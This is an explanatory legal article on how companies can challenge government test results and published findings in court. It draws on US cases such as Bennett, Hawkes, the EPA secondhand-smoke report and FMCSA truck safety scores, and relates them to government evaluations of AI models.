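# Legal challenges to government test results that carry consequences for companies, from bank stress tests to AI model evaluations

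## How a government test result acquires legal and commercial force

Governments test much of what companies make and do. Laboratories measure car exhaust, central banks estimate how lenders would fare in a hypothetical recession, and since 2023 state institutes have tested AI models for abilities such as hacking. Many of these bodies only measure and cannot forbid anything. But buyers and regulators act on the results, so a result can determine who may sell, and often no rule sets out how a company may contest it.

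An *evaluation* here is a test, inspection or measurement of a company's product or conduct by or for a public body. The *evaluation output* is the resulting score, rating, finding, report or designation. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers have conventionally used the word more narrowly to mean benchmarking, which scores models on a shared dataset so that people can compare them. The paper contrasts this usage with an older body of American law on how agencies measure performance, gather evidence and check what they buy.

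### Three routes from a score to a consequence

A government test result can acquire force through enforcement. For example, if the US Army Corps of Engineers finds that a plot of land contains federally protected waters and the owner then discharges material there without a permit, the government can seek penalties, which in 2016 could reach $37,500 a day. Orders that restrict what a company may supply and to whom, such as the US export order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, are also a form of enforcement.

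Procurement is the second. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has announced an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation at the point where federal bodies buy AI through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. A weak result at that point can cost a developer the sale without anybody accusing it of breaking a law. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most documents about it carry the earlier initials.)

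The third way a test result gains force is through its effect on reputation. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and NIST publicised the findings. The notice does not ban the model, but a bank or hospital choosing between models can read it and choose another.

In practice, the routes overlap. In a 1951 case about the Attorney General's list of "Communist" organisations, Justice William Douglas observed that the harm came partly from public opinion and partly from regulators "moving in the wake" of the listing. A published score can harm a company in the same way, first through bad press and then, some months later, through a letter from a regulator.

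### Getting an American court to look at the result

Most challenges to a US agency rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that the act lets people sue if a *final agency action* has harmed them and they have no other adequate remedy in court. A company challenging a test result must therefore meet these conditions before a judge will consider whether the test was sound.

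A company that sues over a test result must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that is fairly traceable to the agency and that a ruling in the company's favour would probably cure. Traceability can be hard to show because the company usually loses money only when somebody else reads the result and acts on it. The Supreme Court considered this kind of indirect loss in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had issued a "biological opinion" concluding that a federal irrigation project was likely to jeopardise two species of fish, and it recommended minimum water levels in certain reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation, a different agency that ran the project, decided to comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to lose water sued over the opinion, and the Court allowed the suit to proceed. It reasoned that a loss resulting from a third party's action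 can be traced to the agency if the agency's statement has a determinative or coercive effect on the third party, but not if the third party chose freely.

*Bennett* also set out a two-part test for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not qualify. It must also settle rights or obligations, or be one from which "legal consequences will flow". The biological opinion met both parts because it changed the law that applied to the Bureau, which could harm the protected fish only if it followed the Service's conditions.

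The Supreme Court's decision in *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016) is the fullest guide, for test results, to how much legal consequence is enough. Three companies wanted to mine peat on 530 acres in Minnesota. The Corps issued an "approved jurisdictional determination", a formal finding that the wetlands there had a significant connection to a river some 120 miles away and so fell under the Clean Water Act. The finding itself ordered nothing, but it meant that the companies needed a permit. The Court cited a study which found that getting that kind of permit took an average of 788 days and cost an average of $271,596.

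The Corps conceded the first condition. It reached such findings after extensive factfinding and stood by them for five years, and the Court added that a power to revise a decision on new information does not make it provisional. On the second condition, Chief Justice John Roberts began with the opposite finding. A finding of no protected waters would have bound both the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency for five years, giving the owner a safe harbour from government enforcement. A finding that protected waters were present denied the owner that safe harbour, which was a legal consequence. The companies also did not have to start digging and wait to be prosecuted before they could challenge the finding in court.

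The reasoning in *Hawkes* applies fairly directly to scores. If a pass brings some legal benefit, such as an exemption or a presumption of compliance, a company that fails is denied that benefit and has a good argument that the result is final. *Hawkes* is little help when a pass brings only good publicity. The Supreme Court contrasted the Corps's approved determinations with its "preliminary" ones, which merely advised that there *may* be protected waters on a property. An agency that labels its model evaluations preliminary and keeps them advisory in practice will be hard to sue.

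Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the second *Bennett* condition overlaps with the test that separates a *legislative rule*, which has the force of law, from *guidance*, which lacks it. An agency can call its scoring method guidance and skip the rulemaking procedure. If a court accepts the label, the method also has no legal consequences, so it is not final and the company cannot challenge it until the agency enforces something. Appeals courts have ruled both ways on whether a particular guidance document was final.

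Some challenges fail even earlier, because the output is not an agency action at all. The APA covers rules, orders, licences, sanctions and similar actions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have held that agency publications and press releases fall outside that list. The President is not an "agency" under the Act, and a recommendation to the President may not be final. This could matter for CAISI, whose staff were reporting to the White House by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If CAISI gives its findings to the President as advice and the President decides, a company might have no reviewable agency action to challenge, though it could still bring a constitutional claim.

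Filing deadlines are less of a problem. The default limit is six years, and since a 2024 ruling that period begins when the agency's action injures the particular plaintiff. A start-up can therefore challenge a final rule issued before the company existed, unless a specific statute sets a shorter deadline.

### Grounds for setting a result aside

Once in court, a company can argue that the agency had no statutory authority for what it did. This argument has been stronger since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and they must respect a statute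 that gives the agency discretion. So an agency that reads a power to "develop standards" as a power to fail products should expect no deference on that reading, although its measurements may still receive some. This matters for CAISI, whose job includes managing voluntary agreements with AI developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* expresses doubt that more money alone would give CAISI the authority its role demands.

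The company can also object to how the agency adopted its method. Before a legislative rule binds anyone, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and explain the final version, a procedure called *notice and comment*. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but not so much that the affected companies had no fair chance to respond. A court can set aside a rule adopted without this procedure. Guidance and interpretive rules are exempt, and an agency can dispense with the procedure for good cause, for instance where it would be impracticable. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the pass mark binds anyone or only informs them.

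In *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, the court examines the agency's reasoning. It asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and rationally connected the facts to its choice. An agency fails if it ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation conflicts with its own evidence. The court judges the decision on the *administrative record*, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided, and on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply a better reason later.

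This is where a company would challenge the test itself. Ho and colleagues list several weaknesses of AI benchmarks. A model may have seen the test questions in training. A fixed set of questions provides little information about how people will use the product. Once every model scores near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. An agency that knew of such a flaw but didn't address it in its record would be vulnerable to a challenge. If it discussed the flaw and explained why it used the test anyway, it would probably win, since judges don't substitute their own judgment for the agency's and are sometimes especially deferential on scientific and technical predictions.

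The remaining ground is due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away life, liberty or property. Companies whose reputations an agency has damaged often invoke it, but the argument usually fails because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). In late 1972 two police chiefs in the Louisville area sent some 800 merchants a flyer headed "Active Shoplifters" that included the name and photograph of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested for shoplifting but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge shortly afterwards. Davis's supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again but did not fire him.

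Davis argued that the police had taken part of his liberty without a hearing. The Court disagreed, holding that reputation alone, "apart from some more tangible interests such as employment", is neither liberty nor property, and that a person whom officials defame must rely on ordinary defamation law. Otherwise, Justice William Rehnquist wrote, the Constitution would become a "font of tort law". He treated the same limit as applying to claims against federal officials.

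Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call *stigma-plus*, official damage to reputation violates due process only if the victim also loses a legal right or status. *Paul* distinguished an earlier case in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker. She won because the posting also made it unlawful to sell her alcohol. A company that only loses customers after a bad score has not lost a legal right or status. A formal ban from bidding for public contracts is much more likely to meet the test.

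### Why damages are rare

A company that wins under the APA gets the decision set aside but cannot recover its lost sales, because the Act does not authorise money damages. The Congressional Research Service names two other statutes that allow claims for money against the United States. The Tucker Act covers breach of contract and certain other claims, but it helps only a company that has a contract or a statute entitling it to payment. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongs that federal employees commit in the course of their work, but its exceptions limit its use against a botched test.

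The Federal Tort Claims Act leaves companies very few claims against the government over a faulty test. Its discretionary-function exception protects choices that involve policy judgment, which will mostly cover decisions about which hazards to test for, how strict to be and when to publish. The exception would not cover a technician who ignored a mandatory test protocol, because the protocol left no choice. But the Act also excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation, which the Supreme Court has read to include careless misstatements. In 1961 the Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house because they relied on a negligent federal appraisal. The same clause excludes libel, slander and interference with contract rights, which are roughly the claims a company would bring over a false failing score.

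### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU counterpart is the *action for annulment* under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company asks the EU courts, normally the General Court first, to cancel an act of an EU institution, and it generally has two months to do so. The act must have binding legal effects, which excludes recommendations, opinions and preparatory steps, much as under *Bennett*. A company can sue if the act is addressed to it or is of direct and individual concern to it, and the conditions are somewhat easier for challenges to certain general rules. The possible grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, infringement of the Treaties or of rules made under them, and misuse of powers. Damages require a separate action, which has its own demanding conditions.

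The UK has no single statutory test of finality. In England and Wales, a company with a sufficient interest must ask the High Court for permission to seek *judicial review* promptly, and in most cases within three months. The traditional grounds are illegality, irrationality and procedural unfairness, and the court considers whether the body acted lawfully rather than whether it was right. Judges have been willing to review non-binding reports and advice, so this is the most open of the three systems for a company that has received an unfavourable report but no formal sanction. They can still refuse a remedy, for example if the outcome would very probably have been the same had the body acted lawfully, and unlawfulness alone does not entitle the company to damages.

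### An invented example

Suppose a US agency tests a company's language model, gives it 41 points out of 100 against a pass mark of 60, and publishes the score. A federal department then stops buying the model. A month later, a private insurer cancels its subscription, citing the score.

A court would probably decline to review the score's publication alone. The agency has finished its work, so the first *Bennett* condition is met, but the score does not determine anyone's legal rights. If a regulation barred federal purchases of any model scoring below 60, the score would determine whether the company was eligible to sell its model to the government, as the finding in *Hawkes* determined whether the landowners had a safe harbour.

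The department's decision is the best target for a challenge, but the company's options depend on the form that decision took. If the department excluded the company from a competition for a contract, the company can protest. Most protesters go to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, which is not a court. The company can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which applies the APA's standards to such disputes. There it can argue that relying on the 41 was arbitrary, which indirectly challenges the test. If the department broke an existing contract, the company has a contract claim. But if there was no contract or competition and the department simply placed no further orders, there may be nothing to review.

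No court can review the insurer's cancellation under the APA, because the insurer is not an agency. The company can sue the insurer only for breach of contract, and that claim may well fail if the subscription allowed cancellation. The company can also cite the lost revenue as evidence of injury in a suit against the agency, but the court would still ask whether withdrawing the score would bring the insurer back.

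### Two kinds of uncertainty

A company may not know the standard before it is tested. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models in August 2026 and had not released it as of the following month. After a bad result, the company has to guess whether the result is final enough to challenge in court. If it sues too early, it loses on that point, and if it waits for enforcement, it may already have lost its customers. Many firms in this position will presumably change the product or lobby instead of suing, which leaves the law untested.

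The regulator does not know whether its method required notice and comment or whether its record would survive judicial review, and winning in court may not settle either question. If a judge dismisses a case because the score was not a final agency action, the agency keeps its score without learning whether the method was lawful. It finds out only when the score starts to have legal consequences, and by then other agencies may have based purchasing rules on it. Writing the pass mark into a regulation would let the company know where it stands, but it would also expose the agency's scores to challenge, which gives the agency some reason to keep its tests informal.

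## Published findings without binding effect: respirators, tobacco smoke, dioxin and product complaints

A published finding that binds nobody is the hardest kind of test result to challenge in an American court, although it can wipe out a season's sales. On 9 November 1959 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare announced that cranberries from the Northwest contained a weed killer. The government later declared 99% of the national crop clean, but most Americans had already gone without cranberries at Thanksgiving, and by Christmas the industry had a surplus worth $20 million. Chief Judge Patricia Wald retold the story in a footnote to the D.C. Circuit's *Industrial Safety Equipment Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of the suits against federal agencies.)

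### The respirator guide

The case concerned breathing equipment for people who work around asbestos. Federal rules let employers choose among thirteen certified types of respirator. In April 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research body that helps certify the equipment, published a guide that ranked all thirteen and recommended two. Both were "supplied-air" models, which do not rely on filtering the air in the room. In a note marked "Important", the agencies acknowledged that the regulations allowed the other eleven and even required NIOSH to certify them. They still advised against using those eleven near asbestos, "as a matter of public health policy".

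The manufacturers' trade association sued that June. It argued that the agencies had in effect decertified eleven lawful products, which amounted to making a new rule without notice and comment. It also argued that the certificates were the manufacturers' property and that the guide destroyed their market value without due process.

The EPA replied that courts can never review a publication that has no binding force. Wald thought that went too far. She criticised a 1948 precedent that had treated agency publicity as immune from review, because it left companies unprotected against false or unauthorised statements. She then considered whether publicity could fit any of the agency actions listed in the Administrative Procedure Act, including "sanction". She wrote that an agency "intent on penalizing a party through adverse publicity" might well have imposed a sanction, especially if the publicity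 was false. But the manufacturers had no evidence that the agencies meant to punish anyone, and they had not claimed that the guide was false.

The court rejected their remaining argument, that the guide was a rule. NIOSH would still certify all thirteen types on the same grounds, and the guide repeatedly stated that the less protective models met the regulations. Any lost sales would come from the "reactions and choices of industry customers and workers". The property claim failed for much the same reason, since every manufacturer still held a valid certificate.

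The manufacturers probably gave up their best argument when they chose not to attack the guide's accuracy. The court expressly left open whether a company can obtain review when an agency intentionally spreads false information. Such a narrow exception would help a company that could show bad faith, but an honest agency that ran a poor test would probably still be safe from review.

### The passive-smoking report

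The tobacco industry challenged the accuracy of an official finding and persuaded a trial judge, but the ruling did not stand. In January 1993 the EPA published a report that classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. The EPA acted under the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act of 1986, which required it to study indoor air, publish its findings and consult an advisory group that included industry representatives, but gave it no power to regulate.

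Tobacco growers and cigarette companies sued in North Carolina that June. The judge decided in 1994 that he could hear the case because the report was definitive and had immediate practical effects. Four years later he ruled for the companies. ELR's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), a summary of that ruling for environmental lawyers, lists his findings against the agency. The EPA had not set up the advisory group. It had publicly committed to a conclusion before the research began and had left out nearly half of the available studies. When its normal method did not produce a statistically significant link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, it changed the method. The judge vacated the first six chapters of the report.

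The EPA appealed, and more than three years after hearing argument the Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed. *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002) held that the report was not final agency action because it had no legal consequences. Both sides agreed that the EPA had finished its work, which was the other half of the test, and the court did not consider whether the science was sound. Congress had barred the EPA from regulating under this Act. Other bodies had acted on the report, including the General Services Administration, which relied on it in part when it banned smoking in its vehicles. But the General Services Administration and every private business that restricted smoking had been free to ignore the report.

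The judges also worried that if pressure on third parties were enough, as the companies argued, almost anything the government published could end up in court. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief for the companies, took the opposite view in its case page *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998). It argued that a government finding that a product causes cancer can do severe damage, so the people it harms should be able to contest it. The court called the practical consequences "great" and noted that nobody had explained why the EPA kept the industry off the advisory group, but it said such complaints belonged in politics.

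The companies might have done better with a smaller target. The court pointed out in a footnote that they had never challenged the smoking ban in government vehicles, and the government's own brief suggested that such a suit might have been unobjectionable. A court hearing it could have asked whether the ban rested on bad evidence. But winning would only have let people smoke in some government cars, and the report would have stayed in print. (The trial judge's criticisms concerned the EPA's procedure and its handling of the evidence. Later reviews, including the Surgeon General's in 2006, also concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.)

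### Dioxin and duties in other agencies' rules

A year before the tobacco decision, a different appeals court had agreed to review almost the same kind of finding. The Department of Health and Human Services must regularly publish a list of substances that are "known" or "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. It moved dioxin, a chemical that forms when PVC plastic burns, from "reasonably anticipated" to "known". Brevet Industries, which made disposable plastic connectors for heart surgery and depended on PVC for over 95% of its sales, sued alongside regulatory consultant Jim Tozzi and two restaurant-trade plaintiffs.

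The department does not regulate anything on the basis of its list, and the document's preamble described it as "for informational purposes only". The D.C. Circuit held in *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001) that a court could review the listing anyway, mainly because other rules imposed duties based on it. The federal workplace safety agency required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen, and laboratories had to adopt special procedures for those in the "known" category. Mine operators and some state regulators also had duties that depended on the list. The judges cited these duties to distinguish the listing from the respirator guide, which had triggered no obligations.

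The General Services Administration read the EPA's smoking report and decided for itself how to respond, while a laboratory using a newly listed carcinogen had to follow a rule already in force. This difference seems to distinguish the tobacco and dioxin cases, and it has little to do with the quality of the science or the size of the loss. The D.C. Circuit also reasoned that a statute required the list, that the department announced the change in the Federal Register, and that it could not remove a substance without repeating the procedure. So a cross-reference in another agency's rule may not be enough by itself to support a challenge, but without one a company's position is weak. When the chemical company Chemours challenged an EPA health advisory about a pollutant in drinking water in 2022, the Third Circuit dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

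The opinion does not identify any duty that fell on Brevet. The company's losses would come from hospitals that stopped buying PVC, and the court accepted those losses as grounds for standing because the listing would be a "substantial factor" in the hospitals' decisions. A company may therefore be able to rely on a legal duty that the finding places on somebody else. This also means the testing body doesn't fully control whether courts can review its results. A published AI model evaluation resembles the respirator guide until a purchasing rule or a state law attaches consequences to the score.

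Brevet then lost on the merits. In 1996 the department had added a paragraph to its criteria that allowed scientists to consider how a substance causes cancer in the body as well as studies of exposed people. Brevet said the paragraph applied only to the weaker category. The department said it applied to both, and pointed out that the new paragraph's margins were wider than those of the paragraphs above it. The judges deferred to the department's reading of its own criteria, even though one of its scientific advisory boards had voted against the upgrade. A court today would have less room to defer, because in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court limited such deference to genuinely ambiguous rules.

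### The Information Quality Act

Congress has tried to give companies another way to dispute official information. The Information Quality Act of December 2000 was a short section of a spending bill (Copeland, 2006, *The Information Quality Act*). It required the White House's Office of Management and Budget to issue guidelines on the quality of the information that federal agencies publish. Anyone affected can ask the agency to correct an error, and can appeal within the agency if it refuses.

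But the Act does not mention courts, and judges have mostly declined to infer a role for them. In the leading case, *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), salt producers and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged government statements about salt and blood pressure. The Fourth Circuit held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness. Without such a right, the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that a court could recognise, so they had no standing.

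A company can still use the Act's correction procedure to put an error on record, but it should not expect a judge to enforce it. Industry groups thought this had changed in 2010, when the D.C. Circuit described the budget office's guidelines as "binding" in a dispute over how much a small-cigar manufacturer owed under a tobacco programme. *D.C. Circuit Beats 9th Circuit to the Punch* (2010), from CRE, an advocacy group that campaigns on data quality, said the Act was now subject to judicial review. That conclusion relies too heavily on one word, and the manufacturer lost its claim under the Act. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wishful Thinking on the Right* called the decision "arcane".

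### Section 6(b) and the right to a retraction

Makers of consumer goods have much stronger protection under section 6(b) of the US *Consumer Product Safety Act* of 1972. The section applies to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which deals with hazards in household products. Before the CPSC publishes information from which the public could readily identify a manufacturer, it must normally give that manufacturer at least 15 days' notice, a summary of the information and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances. If the CPSC later finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading about a product's safety, it must retract it as prominently as it made the original statement.

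The Commission had collected accident reports from television manufacturers, and consumer groups requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The manufacturers won in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), where the Supreme Court held that section 6(b)'s safeguards apply to records released on request as well as to the Commission's own announcements.

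Critics say the section leads to deaths. Alex Hoehn-Saric, then the Commission's chair, said it had "hamstrung" the agency, and he backed a bill to repeal it, according to NBC News. Officials must consult the manufacturer even when they think a product is dangerous enough to recall. Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* describes an earlier, narrower proposal, which sought mainly to stop companies from going to court before the Commission released information about them.

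Defenders of section 6(b) say a warning is useful only if it is right. Two other commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak on the Retraction* that the section is "not a gag order" but a form of due process. The cranberry episode supports them, since the all-clear came too late for Thanksgiving. The critics have the stronger argument when a manufacturer uses the notice period to stall, but the Commission must only hear the manufacturer and does not need its agreement. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces "Record-Breaking Week" of Enforcement Actions Against Chinese Manufacturers* describes a week in which the Commission issued 28 recalls and warnings about Chinese products, many without the companies' final approval.

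The defenders of section 6(b) have won for now. President Trump removed Hoehn-Saric and two other commissioners in May 2025, and in August the CPSC withdrew its proposals to amend the section 6(b) regulations.

### The complaints database and Company Doe

In 2008, Congress relaxed the safeguards for safety complaints. It required the Commission to run a public, searchable database of them and exempted them from section 6(b)'s notice rules. The site, SaferProducts.gov, opened in March 2011, and the Consumer Federation of America (2012) counted more than 11,500 complaints by December 2012. The Commission does not have to verify a complaint before posting it, but a manufacturer can object that a report is confidential or materially inaccurate, as McGuireWoods' *Fourth Circuit Sets Precedent CPSIA Database Disclosure* (2014) explains. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing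 Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014) gives the business objection that unverified reports put responsible companies' reputations at risk and serve consumers badly.

In October 2011 a manufacturer calling itself Company Doe sued to stop the Commission from posting a complaint that attributed an infant's death to its product. The Washington Examiner's *Fourth Circuit sides with court transparency* reported that the trial judge found that the complaint was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm related to the product's use. He permanently barred the Commission from posting it. He had let the company litigate under a false name with every document under seal, and he blacked out nearly all of the facts and expert evidence in the opinion he released.

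Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit ordered the record unsealed and held that the company should not have been allowed a pseudonym. Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers, then identified itself as the plaintiff, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*. The appeal did not concern the ban on posting the complaint. A company can still win on these facts, but it now has to repeat the allegation in open court under its own name, which for some companies will be worse than an entry among thousands in a database.

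### A warning about weighted blankets

Dreamland Baby, which sells weighted sleep sacks for infants, also relied on Section 6(b) in a recent challenge to a warning that named no company. In 2022 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents against weighted sleep products, and two federal health agencies adopted its advice. In November 2023 the Commission voted 3–1 against starting work on a mandatory standard for the products. It then added "Don't use weighted blankets or weighted swaddles" to its website, supported only by two links to the health agencies' sites. Dreamland requested a retraction in July 2024 and sued after the Commission refused.

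The respirator manufacturers failed because a guide that binds nobody is not an agency action. Dreamland avoided that problem in *Dreamland Baby Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government disputed whether the website's advice was a final agency action, but it did not dispute that the refusal to retract was one, so Judge Rudolph Contreras did not need to decide the status of the advice. A retraction procedure can give a company something to challenge even when the original statement has no legal consequences.

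Contreras dismissed most of the company's claims but let it argue that the refusal was arbitrary, because he could not tell what the Commission had relied on. The Commission's own data linked weighted products to five infant deaths and eight injuries, which together with the health agencies' advice would probably have justified the warning. But if the Commission had merely copied other agencies that had no data either, the decision would seem arbitrary. In February 2026 NCLA, the legal group that represents Dreamland, argued that the administrative record did not settle the question. Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets* reported that the court later sent the matter back to the Commission because the agency had not adequately explained the warning or its refusal to withdraw it. The Commission may be able to satisfy the court with a better explanation, without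 withdrawing the warning.

Section 6(b) was less effective against one commissioner's personal campaign. Richard Trumka Jr. had urged retailers to stop selling weighted sleep products and had linked to a newspaper article that named Dreamland. The company argued that the link identified it and entitled it to advance notice. Contreras doubted the government's claim that a link could never count as identifying a company, but he found no violation clear enough to support the type of claim Dreamland brought. A competitor, Nested Bean, says Trumka's statements cut its sales by 80%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Infant Weighted Blanket Maker Sues Over Regulator's Warnings* (2025). Dreamland has filed a separate suit for $90 million (Konnath, *Baby Co. Says CPSC's 'False' Safety Concerns Tanked Sales*, 2025). If that suit rests on the Federal Tort Claims Act, the Act's exceptions for misrepresentation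 and libel will be hard to overcome.

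## Truck safety scores in the United States

The US Department of Transportation began scoring truck and bus companies in the 1990s to choose which ones to inspect. Its Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) now does the scoring, and in 2012 it had a little over 1,000 staff to oversee some 531,000 companies. Insurers, freight customers and the Pentagon also used the scores for their own purposes, which caused much of the legal trouble.

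### How the score works

The current system, the Safety Measurement System, replaced an older one in December 2010. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the calculations. Inspectors, mostly state and local police, stop trucks at the roadside and record violations. The system sorts these into six categories, including unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and hours of service (the limits on how long a driver may work). A seventh category counts crashes.

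Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10. It also has a time weight, which is 3 for the first six months, 2 for the next six and 1 for the year after that, and then the violation drops out. The system multiplies the two weights, adds up the results and divides by a measure of how much the company was exposed to being caught. For hours of service that measure is the number of inspections. For unsafe driving it is the size of the fleet, because speeding is often the reason for the inspection:

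violation rate = sum of (severity × time weight) ÷ (average number of trucks × mileage factor)

Finally, the system groups companies that have had similar numbers of inspections, violations or crashes, and ranks the companies within each group from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst. An ordinary freight company ranked at or above 65 for unsafe driving, or 80 for vehicle maintenance, may receive a warning letter or face an investigation.

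Suppose a company has one long-haul truck that covers 70,000 miles a year, which makes the mileage factor 1. In the past two months, inspectors have stopped it twice and each time recorded an unsafe-driving violation of severity 5. Each violation counts for 5 × 3 = 15, so the rate is 30. The company has no percentile yet, because the system ranks only companies with at least three inspections that found unsafe-driving violations. A third inspection then finds the truck unlawfully parked, a violation of severity 1, which raises the rate to 33. The company is now ranked against others with three to eight such inspections. A ten-truck company with the same record would have a rate of 3.3, so the one-truck company will come near the top of the ranking. The parking violation will probably have moved it from having no percentile to being on the list for intervention.

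### The auditors' findings

In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), the Government Accountability Office rebuilt the scores of almost 315,000 companies from two years of data and then counted their crashes over the following 18 months. Nearly all the one-truck companies that received an unsafe-driving score were above the threshold.

About two-thirds of the companies had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors saw many of them only rarely. One more violation can raise the rate of a company with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a company with 100. The GAO found that rates generally became more precise at around 10 to 20 observations, but FMCSA would calculate an hours-of-service score from three inspections. The link between violations and crashes was also hard to establish. For each of 593 of the roughly 750 rules that the auditors examined, fewer than 1% of companies had a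 violation, and only two rules had a substantial and reliable relationship with crashes in every test.

The auditors then tried a stricter version, which scored a company only if it had at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one score | 89,212 | 44,008 |
| Companies labelled high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
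| Share of high-risk companies that later crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Crashes involving high-risk companies | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles in the high-risk group | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The stricter version does better in the third and fourth rows, but the last row suggests that much of the gain came from picking bigger companies, which have more crashes because they have more trucks. The two high-risk groups were about equally dangerous per truck. The GAO's point about individual companies still holds, because FMCSA labelled as high-risk more than 4,000 companies that did not crash at all in the period, many of them too small to measure well.

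FMCSA replied that the scores were reliable for their stated purpose. It said that waiting for 20 observations before scoring a company would be "poor risk management" and would cut its oversight to 10% of the industry, and that a company without a crash could still be at risk of one. This is a good answer if the score only decides which companies FMCSA looks at next. FMCSA sent 24,126 warning letters in 2012, and a letter to the wrong company does little harm, but a freight customer who sees the same score may hire a different carrier.

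### From inspection tool to market signal

FMCSA's predecessor put the scores online in 1999, and insurers and freight customers soon checked them routinely. When FMCSA announced the new system in 2010, it said it would supply safety data to "stakeholders such as shippers". The GAO reported that by 2014 the Department of Defense had included the scores in its minimum criteria for companies that carry hazardous munitions, and that FMCSA had released a phone app that showed passengers the scores of bus companies. Brokers, the firms that match freight with trucks, also used the scores.

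Three trade associations sued just before the scores launched in 2010, arguing that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) was creating a new fitness standard without notice and comment. They settled in March 2011 in return for a disclaimer on the website. Under the disclaimer, readers should not draw conclusions about a company's overall safety from the scores alone, and a company may operate unless FMCSA has rated it "unsatisfactory" or ordered it to stop. FMCSA assigns that rating after an investigation, separately from the percentile scores.

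In May 2012 FMCSA posted slides that encouraged the public to use its databases, including the scores, to "help make sound business judgments". That advice is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. A coalition of trucking companies, brokers and trade associations sued that July. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Appeals court rejects broker suit against CSA* summarised the coalition's complaint that the agency "deputizes" shippers and brokers to decide which companies are fit.

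The court dismissed the coalition's challenge to the slides as too late in *Alliance for Safe, Efficient and Competitive Truck Transportation v. FMCSA* (2014). The Hobbs Act, which governs such challenges, allows 60 days instead of the usual six years, and courts may not extend the period. The slides only explained a system that FMCSA had announced and launched in 2010, so the coalition was more than a year late. The coalition had called the slides an "astonishing" change of policy, but Chief Judge Merrick Garland wrote, "We are not astonished." He did not need to decide whether the slides were a final agency action. He also cited the disclaimer as evidence that the scores were not fitness ratings, since the coalition's members had insisted on its wording and agreed that it was accurate.

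Neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether the method was sound. The best evidence against it, the GAO's audit, appeared in February 2014, about three years after the deadline for challenging the launch. This problem will be common with scoring systems, because showing that a score predicts badly takes years of results. A company that had to sue over a new AI evaluation within 60 days would have little evidence beyond the test's design.

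### Congress hides the percentiles

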